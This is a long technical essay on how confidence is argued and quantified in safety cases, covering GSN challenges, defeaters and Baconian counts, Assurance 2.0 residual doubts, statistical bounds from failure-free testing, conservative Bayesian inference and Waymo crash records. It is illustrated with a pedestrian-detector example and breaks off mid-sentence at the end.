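Unlike core GSN, the square symbols show readers where to find the reasons for a step, but they don't show whether those reasons are good. Since SCSC recommends confidence arguments only for assertions that are especially important, unusual or difficult to support, a reader also can't tell from the graph whether everyone accepts an unmarked step or nobody has examined it.

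There is little evidence of how much the split helps. Hawkins and colleagues report clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument, but they describe this as preliminary experience and give no measurements. Their worked example, a hypothetical insulin pump, shows how weak the support in a confidence argument can be. One reason they give for trusting the pump's design document is that nobody has reported deficiencies in the word processor that produced it, which is hard to believe of any commercial word processor. Their second reason, that testing the pump would reveal errors in the document, is much better, but the two appear in identical boxes.

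Machine learning also makes the two arguments harder to separate. Errors in test labels affect only what people know about the detector, but errors in training labels can change how it behaves, so a claim about training labels could reasonably go in the safety argument. Burton and colleagues instead put the sufficiency of the training data in a confidence argument. Either choice is defensible, but with theirs, a reviewer who reads only the safety argument could miss a cause of accidents.

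A more serious limitation is that the method has no rule for combining doubts. An author could show that the deficit at each of ten claim points is tolerable and still have a weak case, because small doubts can accumulate. Strong evidence in one place can also make up for a deficit in another. Hawkins and colleagues recognise that overall confidence is more complex than the sum of its parts and assign the problem to the overall confidence argument, but give no procedure for it. They accept that confidence can be expressed as the probability that a claim is true, and leave the calculation to people who find it useful. In their view, qualitative reasoning about sources of doubt has to come first unless the evidence is purely statistical.

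They do offer a test for when a single deficit is small enough. The effort spent on it should reflect the risk it poses, which experts judge from how likely the assertion is to be false and how badly its failure would damage the safety argument. This resembles the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". It is sensible advice for allocating effort, but it requires estimating how likely the assertion is to be false, which the deficit leaves uncertain. Two experts could disagree widely about that likelihood for the route-selection deficit, and the method gives no way to resolve their disagreement.

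### Doubts about the confidence argument itself

A confidence argument has its own evidence, context and inferences, any of which can be wrong. If the reason to trust the labels is that two labelling teams worked separately, a sceptic can ask for evidence that they did, then question that evidence, and so on without end.

Hawkins and colleagues say that an author should stop dividing a claim when "no reasonable observer would deny" that the cited item is positive evidence for it. They add that developers cannot remove every deficit and must eventually judge that further work would cost more than the risk justifies. For large cases, they also let authors focus on the assertions that matter most for reducing risk.

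This is a reasonable practical answer, since every argument has to stop somewhere, and signed work records may be enough to show that two teams labelled the images separately. But "positive evidence" is a low standard. No reasonable observer would deny that a single afternoon's test drive is positive evidence that the detector works. The stopping rule establishes only that an item supports a claim, so experts still have to judge whether the support is sufficient, given the cost and risk.

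Hawkins tries to make that judgement more reliable by changing how people build the case. In his 2025 method, after adding each level of the risk argument, the author looks for ways to challenge it and adds a confidence argument only where a challenge requires one. Independent reviewers then examine the result. In the pedestrian case, the author would have to ask whether G2 and G3 are enough to establish G1 before citing either test report, and could add a subgoal about dirty cameras if they are not.

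## Defeaters and arguing by removing doubts

A defeater is a stated reason why part of a safety case might fail. It is more specific than an assurance deficit, which is a gap in knowledge. For example, "nobody has tested the detector on people in wheelchairs" is an assurance deficit, while "the detector misses most people in wheelchairs" is a defeater, which testers can show to be true or false. Some methods go further than Hawkins's search for challenges by including both the challenges and their answers in the argument.

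### Three kinds of defeater

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) treats each step of a safety case as a rule with exceptions: if we have evidence E, then usually claim C is true, unless R, S, T and so on. The exceptions are called defeaters, and the list is left open because nobody can name them all. Defeaters come in three kinds, depending on what they attack.

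| Kind | Target | Pedestrian-detection example | Consequence if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Claim | On unlit roads, the vehicle detects pedestrians too late to stop. | G1 is false. |
| Undermining | Evidence | The people who labelled the road recordings overlooked pedestrians in dark clothing. | The miss rate in Sn1 is wrong, but G2 may still be true. |
| Undercutting | Inference | Neither test covers a camera half covered in mud. | G2 and G3 do not establish G1, but G1 may still be true. |

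The argument is missing a subgoal about the muddy camera, and core GSN has no symbol for a missing subgoal. An author who records the muddy camera as a defeater can show the gap before deciding how to fill it.

Authors use these terms differently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. The GSN standard's guidance on challenges gives those two words different meanings: a "rebuttal" is a challenge with its own supporting argument, and "undercutting" means citing counter-evidence directly. According to a footnote, another part of the standard uses the words differently.

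### How GSN version 3 draws a challenge

In version 3 of the standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group draws a challenge as a dashed line with an open arrowhead. The line starts at an ordinary goal or solution and can point to any symbol or arrow in the graph. A cross over the target shows that the challenge has defeated it. If the line starts at a goal, the challenge is complete only when that goal has its own argument and evidence.

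Because the support for G1 is indivisible, an author can't aim a challenge at the two arrows below it, and has to insert a strategy between G1 and its subgoals and challenge that instead. With invented facts, the result could look like this:

- S1 (strategy between G1 and its subgoals G2 and G3): Argument by type of test.
- CG1 (goal that challenges S1): The road recordings and the simulations lack the same kinds of pedestrian.
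  - CSn1 (solution that supports CG1): Records showing that engineers built the simulations from the recordings.
- CCSn1 (solution that challenges CG1): Survey of new recordings, on routes that another team chose, which found no kind of pedestrian that the simulations lacked.

Before the survey, S1 has a cross over it. When the survey defeats CG1, the author puts crosses on CG1 and its dashed line, and removes the cross from S1, which is valid again. The standard also allows a different process, in which a new challenge only casts doubt on its target until somebody resolves the challenge. Readers therefore need to know which process the author followed.

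If the survey had confirmed the challenge, the author would have had to decide how far up the graph its effects extended. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. In one of its examples, a goal loses its field evidence but remains valid, with weaker support, because the arguments about the product and the development process still hold.

Assurance 2.0, a stricter method, has fixed rules for how defeaters affect claims. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, a claim counts as unsupported while a defeater against it is confirmed or still open, and so does every claim that depends on it. The claim doesn't count as false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. These rules are easier to apply consistently, but they treat an argument that has lost one of its three supports the same as one that has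 lost all three.

### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough and colleagues record challenges and also base confidence on removing them. Their method, eliminative argumentation, develops the philosopher Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that people should establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. The person writing the safety case lists the defeaters of all three kinds for each step, then looks for evidence that each one is false. Confidence grows as defeaters are removed. In a later talk, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), Goodenough called confidence the "absence of doubt". BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, reports using the technique for its 2018 certification.

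The measure of confidence is a "Baconian" count, x|y, where y is the number of defeaters on the list and x is the number removed. The count can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves only one. A count of 0|4 means that nobody has yet removed any of the four doubts, not that the claim is false.

The 2012 report illustrates the count with a small program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so severe that the program fails whenever that block runs. One test runs three of the four blocks successfully, with these results:

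- Rebutting defeaters: 3|4. Each block might contain such an error, and the test has cleared three blocks.
- Undercutting defeaters: 1|1. By definition, a block that has run successfully cannot contain such an error, so the inference is safe.
- Undermining defeaters: 0|3. Somebody may have wrongly marked the test as passed, the result may belong to another version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be wrong.

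The total is 4|8. For a claim with several subclaims, the author combines the lists, counts duplicates once, and adds the defeaters of the inference that joins them. If G2 has 5|6, G3 has 3|4 and the inference to G1 has 1|2, then G1 has 9|12. If G2 and G3 have the same open doubt, that the same team chose the routes, the total becomes 9|11. The rule avoids double counting, but it treats a doubt that affects both subclaims as no worse than a doubt that affects one.

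The same test raises an ordinary probability estimate only slightly. If each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such an error, the probability that the program has none is already $0.999^4 \approx 0.996$ before any testing. Clearing three blocks raises it to 0.999, while the count of rebutting defeaters goes from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues think the count better explains why the test should increase confidence. I think the probability estimates how likely the claim is to be true, while the count records how much of a list somebody has checked.

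### Why 9|10 may be worse than 2|2

Suppose two teams examine the claim that the detector finds pedestrians at the required rate. Team A lists ten doubts. Nine are about clerical errors, such as a corrupted file or a wrong date in the test log, and each has a 0.1% chance of being true. The tenth, that the detector misses too many pedestrians after dark, has a 20% chance. Team A removes the nine clerical doubts and leaves the tenth.

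Team B lists and then removes two doubts: the one about darkness, and a 10% chance that the labellers overlooked enough people to invalidate the result. If the doubts are independent and each removal is conclusive, the chances are as follows.

| | Doubts removed | Chance that a listed doubt is true, before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 9 of 10 | 20.7% | 20% |
| Team B | 2 of 2 | 28% | 0% |

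Team A has removed more doubts but reduced the chance of a problem by less than one percentage point. The count doesn't show this because it weights every doubt equally.

Team B's perfect score is unreliable too, because the 0% covers only the doubts the team listed, and the easiest way to get a perfect score is to list very few. If a reviewer adds a doubt about dirty cameras, the score drops from 2|2 to 2|3, although the vehicle and its evidence haven't changed.

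Even honest authors can get different counts from the same evidence. The test of the four-block program gives 3|4 if the author lists a doubt for each block, but 1|2 if the author lists one for each of the two paths through the program, though one doubt remains in both cases. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare counts from different arguments. They also accept that a better measure would weight defeaters by likelihood or importance, but leave this to later work. Some researchers have since converted defeater counts into subjective opinions, which represent missing knowledge separately from disbelief.

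I would use the count as a to-do list, because an assessor learns almost nothing from "9|10" without the list of doubts. It is more useful to know that one doubt is open and that it concerns darkness.

### Does removing a defeater add confidence?

Suppose an author raises a doubt about the labels, investigates it and finds that the labels are sound. Researchers disagree about whether the claim now deserves more confidence than it did before the doubt came up.

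Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, an author who has refuted a defeater assesses the claim as if the defeater had never been raised, so the refutation does not increase confidence in the claim. The best reason for this view is that a false objection is not evidence for anything. If refuting objections increased confidence, an author could strengthen a weak case by inventing obviously false objections and refuting them.

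Goodenough and his co-authors hold that removing the defeater does justify more confidence. The best reason for their view is that the claim passed a check it could have failed. Bad labels could have made the claim wrong, and the investigation ruled that out.

A short calculation shows that much of the disagreement is about the starting point. Let $C$ be the claim and $D$ the defeater, and let the bar have its usual meaning of "given". Then

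$$P(C) = P(D)\,P(C\mid D) + P(\neg D)\,P(C\mid \neg D).$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the labels are bad, and the claim has a 30% chance of being true if they are bad and a 95% chance if they are sound. An assessor who allows for bad labels starts with a confidence of $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.82$, which rises to 0.95 when the author removes the doubt. An assessor who never thought about the labels starts at 0.95, drops to 0.82 on hearing the objection, and returns to 0.95 when the author answers it. Removing the doubt only restores the second assessor's initial confidence, which was too high at the time.

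The calculation also gives little weight to far-fetched objections. If $D$ has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, removing it adds almost no confidence. So I think removing a defeater can justify extra confidence, but only in proportion to how plausible and how damaging the defeater was, and a Baconian count doesn't measure either.

In practice the two sides are closer than their rules suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search vigorously for defeaters to guard against confirmation bias, and to keep a record of the refuted ones so that assessors can see which of their questions have already been answered. They also require confidence that no overlooked doubt would change the decision, and that confidence seems to require a thorough search. The GSN standard has elements of both views. Answering a challenge returns the challenged element to valid status, but authors may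 keep the exchange in the finished graph "to add strength".

### Defeaters found in published safety cases

Everything so far depends on people thinking of the right doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects defeaters that others had already found, to help people do this. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. Including arguments their own team had written for small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of them coded the defeaters independently, then agreed on seven categories.

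| Category | What is wrong | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The reasoning is fallacious | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so the author concludes that it will in the air |
| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from those assumed | Strong wind drains the battery early |
| Evidence validity | The evidence is unreliable or incomplete | Tests of the maximum safe wind speed left out turbulence |
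| Requirements | A requirement is missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structural | The design itself is weak | The transmitter has no backup |
| Adversarial | Somebody attacks the system | An attacker jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is incomplete or the world varies | Random turbulence stops the drone avoiding an obstacle |

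The logical category has 18 subtypes, which Gohar and colleagues took from an earlier list of fallacies in safety arguments.

The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, particularly for a team whose doubts have all been about test data. But the categories overlap, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge. Turbulence, for example, appears under both evidence validity and uncertainty, so two reviewers could classify the same doubt differently. The sample of six arguments is also small, and the taxonomy doesn't show which kinds of defeater are common or which have caused accidents. Gohar and colleagues leave user testing to future work.

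Some of the taxonomy's examples also need care. It classifies "the drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems" as the gambler's fallacy, but those flights are evidence of safety, though not proof. If they were independent and resemble future flights, they support a failure rate below about 3% per flight with 95% confidence. A better objection is that 3% may be far too high, or that future flights may be different.

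### Defeater Cards

A defeater should be recorded clearly enough that people can understand it later. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, argue that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers, including some on documenting AI systems and software, and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. They turned these into a one-page form for recording what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how developers will deal with it.

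The main example is a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and must detect other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and the positions those aircraft broadcast. One assumption in the safety argument is that several sensors are more reliable than one. But when the sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15% of 100 test missions, and evasive manoeuvres were more than 1.5 seconds late in two of eight test flights.

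The card's remedy is to stop the camera pointing too close to the sun. This isn't possible on every drone, and the card lists a remaining risk of missed aircraft. The remedy also won't help with cloud or radar clutter. The card doesn't list this problem, but a reader can spot it because both are among the listed triggers. A bare defeater in a GSN graph, such as "sensors may disagree", would not have given the reader enough information to do so.

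The second example is a DNA circuit whose timing drifted in laboratory experiments. Gohar and colleagues have also published twelve more cards from seven systems. These examples show that people can fill in the form for very different technologies, but nobody has yet run a user study to test whether the cards help reviewers find more faults or save them time.

Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out serious defeaters or add many minor ones to make the case look robust. This would deliberately produce a score like Team A's 9|10. A form with a severity field makes this easier to notice, but the author still chooses which defeaters to record. Gohar and colleagues suggest drawing defeaters automatically from logs and failure histories, and having third parties assess the result.

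### Residual doubts in Assurance 2.0

Developers can't remove every defeater. If one turns out to be true, they can change the system or narrow the claim, for example by keeping the vehicle off unlit roads. Otherwise they may knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case is incomplete until developers have dismissed or accepted every defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a systematic way to prioritize defeaters.

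To accept a doubt, developers must show that its risk is below a threshold. The risk combines the likelihood that accepting the doubt is a mistake with the worst consequences if it is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use four categories of doubt. The examples of significant and manageable doubts below are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
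|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt is above the threshold | The vehicle will drive in winter, but nobody has tested it in winter |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | An automatic check of the code could not settle a question, so a person reviewed it |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in total | There are only ten such questions |
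| Negligible | Even many of them together stay below the threshold | Warnings about coding style |

Developers must eliminate or mitigate significant doubts. The finished case may contain only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable as a group. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten questions requiring human review might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

For example, suppose the threshold is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous fault, and each reviewed question carries a 1-in-20,000 chance of one. The total chance for ten questions is at most 1 in 2,000, which is below the threshold, but for a hundred questions it could be as high as 1 in 200, which is five times the threshold.

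Unlike assurance claim points, this grouping accounts for how small doubts accumulate, but only within each group. If a case has five groups of minor doubts, each at 1 in 2,000, every group passes but the total could reach 1 in 400. The four categories include no check on that total, so an assessor should add one.

Developers usually apply the threshold without numbers like these, and they settle all defeaters before calculating any probabilities. They may then leave the residual doubts out of the calculation, on the grounds that only insignificant ones remain after sorting, or give each one a probability of having no effect. Leaving them out is simpler, but an assessor who disagrees about a single "minor" doubt then cannot tell how much it matters.

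## Numbers in a claim and numbers about a claim

People use the phrase "quantitative safety argument" for two different things. In one, a claim in the argument states a number. In the other, somebody outside the argument assigns a number to say how strongly to believe a claim. The pedestrian example could contain both:

- Quantitative claim: The detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000.
- Quantified confidence: The engineers are 95% sure that this claim is true.

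Finding a mistake in the test labels should change the 95% confidence but not the detector's actual miss rate. Either kind of number can also occur alone. An assessor can be 95% sure of a claim with no number in it, such as "the software contains no unreachable code", and many safety cases state a failure rate but no confidence in it.

### Internal and external assessment

Bloomfield and Rushby call the use of numbers in a claim internal assessment and the use of numbers about a claim external assessment. In internal assessment, the top claim includes a probability. For some nuclear systems, this is the chance that a protection system fails when the plant needs it. The subclaims and evidence then contain probabilities too, and each step cites a theory for combining them. Hawkins's stop-sign example works this way when it converts a permitted number of missed signs into a detection rate. In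 external assessment, the top claim is unconditional, for example "the system is correct", and assessors estimate the probability that it is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that one safety case could use internal numbers for variation in the world and external numbers for gaps in knowledge. They also cite two historical cases as warnings, one about expressing doubt in words and one about expressing it in numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision makers read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated engineers' uncertainty about its seals in cold weather.

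An older division concerns how an argument reaches its claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, separate three types:

| Type | How it works | Example for the automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Fixed rules show that a claim is true or false | Timing analysis shows that the brake controller always responds within its limit |
| Probabilistic | Statistics establish a numerical level | Tests show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 |
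| Qualitative | Compliance with rules that bear only indirectly on the claim | The labellers had suitable training and followed a quality standard |

Other things being equal, they prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones and probabilistic ones to qualitative ones. Deterministic arguments are rarely available for the most important claims about a learned detector. Confidence can be quantified for all three types; for example, an assessor may be only 99% sure that a timing analysis used the right model of the processor.

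### What a test with no misses shows

Suppose the detector meets $n$ pedestrians in a test and misses none. If it misses each one independently with probability $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. A high miss rate would make a clean test unlikely, so the usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

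For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

About 3,000 encounters without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. With one miss in $n$ encounters, the upper bound on the rate is about $4.7/n$, so the same claim needs about 4,700 encounters.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that classical confidence, such as the 95% here, describes how hard the test would be for a bad system to pass. If the true miss rate were above 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 3,000 would happen at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread the 95% as the probability that the claim is true, but that probability also depends on what people knew before the test. Suppose that 99 of every 100 designs entering this test miss 1 pedestrian in 500, and the other misses 1 in 10,000. The test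 rejects nearly all the bad designs, but there are so many of them that about a quarter of the designs that pass are bad.

### Three assumptions behind the bound

The derivation assumes the encounters are independent. Suppose the 3,000 pedestrians come from 30 drives with 100 pedestrians each, and the only cause of misses is a smeared lens that blinds the detector for a whole drive. The test then contains 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 3/30, or 10%. To defend the smaller bound, the author has to explain what causes misses and why those causes don't persist from one pedestrian to the next.

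The second assumption, A1, is that the test data represent the operating domain. If only 150 of the 3,000 pedestrians in the test appear at night, a detector that misses 2% of people at night and none by day still has a 5% chance of missing no one in the test. In a service where 40% of encounters happen at night, its overall miss rate would be 0.8%, eight times the claimed limit. The author therefore has to justify the choice of features, such as lighting, on which the test data match the operating domain.

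Finally, the deployed detector must be the same one that was tested. Developers who retrain it can easily rerun the test on the same recordings, but if they used those recordings to find and fix its mistakes, a second error-free run is much weaker evidence. The author needs records of who had access to the test data and an argument that later changes did no harm. All three assumptions need written support, which the author could place at claim points ACP2 and ACP3.

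### How doubt about the argument adds to the risk

A simple formula combines the number in the claim with the number about it. Let $P_{\text{ok}}$ be the probability that the argument's assumptions are true, $R_{\text{ok}}$ the chance of missing a pedestrian if they are, and $R_{\text{not-ok}}$ the chance if they are not. By the ordinary rules of probability, the total chance of a miss is

$$R = P_{\text{ok}}R_{\text{ok}} + (1-P_{\text{ok}})R_{\text{not-ok}}.$$

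With invented values of 0.95, 0.001 and 0.1,

$$R = 0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.00095 + 0.005 = 0.00595.$$

The total is about six times the figure in the claim, and 84% of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. This 5% is unrelated to the 5% in the $3/n$ bound. Ten times as many clean encounters of the same kind would reduce $R_{\text{ok}}$ to 0.0001 but lower the total only to about 0.0051. Reducing the doubt about the argument from 5% to 1% would lower the total to about 0.002. A second sensor that limited $R_{\text{not-ok}}$ to 0.02 would also lower the total to about 0.002.

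$R_{\text{not-ok}}$ is the weak point, because engineers seldom know how badly a system will behave under conditions they failed to foresee. If they assume the worst and set it to 1, the total is about 0.05, whereas setting it to 0.005 gives 0.0012. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding where to focus effort than for producing a single trustworthy figure.

### What a driverless fleet's record can bound

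Driverless taxis now have a large record against which to check claims about harm. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared them with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Their first difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Until 2025, federal rules made companies report contacts as slight as a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes.

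Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 company reports to 977 separate incidents and excluded about a quarter of them, mostly because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or there was no real crash. After reading the narratives of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% to the police.

Waymo is the only company in the study that publishes its driverless mileage. Its vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate was 68% lower than human drivers' rate in the same areas. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Even this count depends on a qualitative judgement about what people report.

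Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles. The table gives approximate crash counts calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The last column extends the reasoning behind the $3/n$ bound to counts above zero and treats the human rate as exact.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | 95% upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
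|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 20% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 22% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 14% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 13% |

These are strong results, and the IIHS study supports them. It found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, although it also had to use Waymo's mileage. The pedestrian figure is more direct evidence for a claim like G1 than any detection rate, because it measures harm. But the bounds apply only to conditions like those covered by the data. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

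The record cannot yet give a useful upper bound on the death rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports they studied. No deaths in 50 million miles gives an upper bound of 3 deaths per 50 million miles, or 6 per 100 million. American drivers averaged 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the absence of deaths was consistent with a rate five times as high.

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and doesn't report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. Even with no deaths in its 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly equal to the 2013 average.

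In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman reaches a similar target of about 300 million fatality-free miles. At the rate he considered, 50,000 paid rides a week, this would have taken about 20 years. Waymo has since grown, so that estimate is out of date, but his other objection, that the calculation assumes no software update ever introduces a defect, still applies. Waymo's totals combine many software releases, so they describe the average past performance of a series of systems, and a new release still needs its own argument.

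Small counts also make comparisons unreliable. Impact NYC concluded in a report that Waymo's vehicles have a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire drivers. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that conclusion. Waymo has had about three such crashes nationally, so one more or one fewer would change its rate by about a third.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

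Developers know more about a vehicle than its mileage. For example, they may have verified a simple backup system that stops it safely. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates before the test. Few assessors hold such detailed opinions. If they choose a convenient distribution instead, they add assumptions that nobody has justified, and those assumptions can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

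Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial opinion. An assessor might state a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal $\epsilon$. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and CBI uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. For $n$ miles without a failure, Zhao and colleagues proved that the lowest confidence that the rate is below a limit $p$, where $p$ is higher than $\epsilon$, is

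$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The worst case puts all the favourable probability exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. Failure-free driving lowers the probability of a failure rate just above $p$ only slowly, because such a rate barely violates the claim.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a vehicle's death rate is no higher than the 2013 average for human drivers. Their goal $\epsilon$ was a rate 100 times lower.

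| Method | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Classical bound | 275 million |
| CBI, 90% sure beforehand that the vehicle meets the goal | 69 million |
| CBI, 10% sure beforehand | 476 million |

In the pedestrian example, an assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the miss rate was at most 1 in 100,000 would need about 755 encounters without a miss to support the claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000, instead of 3,000.

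The saving depends entirely on the 90%, which is quantified confidence about an earlier claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving it from the fraction of similarly verified systems that proved free of safety faults in long service. That may be possible for a simple backup brake, but driverless vehicles as a whole have little such history. With CBI, an assessor doesn't have to invent a full prior but still has to defend $\theta$ with a confidence argument. The method also cannot support a limit below $\epsilon$, however long the test, without further prior evidence.

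A failure during testing can reverse the advantage. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, a vehicle needs 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior (one that treats every failure rate as equally likely) but 3.88 billion under CBI with $\theta = 0.9$. In CBI's worst case after a death, a vehicle that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet it.

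CBI can also quantify the assumption that software updates do no harm. Suppose version A has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough to support the claim in the table. If engineers are certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million for version A because the assessor had a strong prior opinion about A but only a comparison for B. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged vehicle to a new city.

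A prior is conservative only with respect to a particular measure. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) likewise finds that different predictions have different worst-case priors.

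The operating record may also be uncertain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers cases where assessors know how many failures occurred but not which failure modes were involved. In an example with two failures, it calculates confidence for each of the three ways to divide the failures between two modes and uses the lowest result.

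### Revising a claim after release

A safety performance indicator is a measurement from service, with a threshold, that bears on a particular claim or assumption in the safety case. The pedestrian detector could have these invented indicators:

| Part of the argument | Indicator | Threshold for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 | People whom another sensor tracks but the camera detector misses | 16 in 10,000 encounters |
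| A1: 5% of pedestrians appear at night, as in the test data | Share of encounters after dark | 10% |
| G1: the vehicle avoids harming pedestrians | People first detected too close for the vehicle to stop | One |

If the true rate is exactly 1 miss in 1,000, then 10,000 encounters produce 10 misses on average, and 16 or more about 5% of the time by chance. An operator tracking 20 such indicators should therefore expect about one false alarm per period. The night-time indicator could reveal a false assumption within days, long before enough misses had accumulated to establish a rate. The first indicator needs its own justification, because it doesn't count people whom both sensors miss.

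Results from service also change the numbers in the total-risk formula, and they reveal large errors faster than small ones. The assessor began with a 5% chance that the argument was wrong and a 10% miss rate if it was. If the detector misses the first pedestrian it meets, the chance that the argument is wrong rises to 84%. After 50 clean encounters it falls to about 0.03%, provided that the encounters include the conditions in doubt. If a false assumption would raise the miss rate only to 0.5%, the same 50 encounters lower the chance only to about 4%.

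Indicators that are easy to collect can be poor evidence. Developers of driverless cars in California have long counted disengagements, in which control passes from the automation to a human driver. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of disengagement trends useful for planning but unsuitable for supporting safety claims. One plausible reason is that a more cautious test driver takes control more often in the same vehicle.

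Crash rates measure harm directly, but they arrive late. Before each release, Waymo makes a safety case that it is "safe enough", and afterwards it uses the crash record to validate that process. Teoh and colleagues published their independent check in July 2026, using crashes up to December 2024. They consider reading every crash narrative unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS concludes that current federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

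A single event can also challenge a claim without changing the overall rate much. American investigators recently opened an inquiry after a Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One more injury hardly affects a total of 182, but it may be important evidence about a subclaim on children near schools.

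## Calculating confidence with probabilities

An assessor can express confidence in each claim of a safety case as a probability, such as 95%, and doubt as one minus that probability. Each probability is a subjective estimate, ideally agreed among experts. The decision to deploy depends on confidence in the top goal, so the assessor needs a rule for combining the probabilities at every step of the argument.

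### From a test report to a claim

The calculation starts with the evidence, where Bloomfield and Rushby separate two claims that a GSN solution symbol combines. The "measured claim" states what the evidence is, such as "the detector missed 10 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians". The "useful claim" states what the evidence means for the case, such as "the detector misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians in its operating domain". The measured claim is usually close to certain, so the assessor's main task is to estimate the probability of the useful claim given the measured one.

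Before doing so, the assessor should check how well the evidence separates true claims from false ones. One measure is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)},$$

where $E$ is the measured claim and $C$ the useful one. Suppose 95% of adequate detectors would pass a test, but so would 60% of inadequate ones. An assessor who began at 50% should move only to 61% after a pass. If just 5% of inadequate detectors would pass, the same result justifies 95%.

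Most steps also depend on conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby record in a "sideclaim", for example that the testers used the release version of the software. They multiply confidence in the subclaim by confidence in the sideclaim, and by a further factor if the inference itself is uncertain. With 80% confidence in a subclaim, 95% in the inference and 90% in the sideclaim, confidence in the parent claim is $0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 = 68.4\%$.

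### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Steps with several subclaims are harder. Suppose a goal is true whenever all $n$ of its subclaims are true. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is the product of their confidences, so

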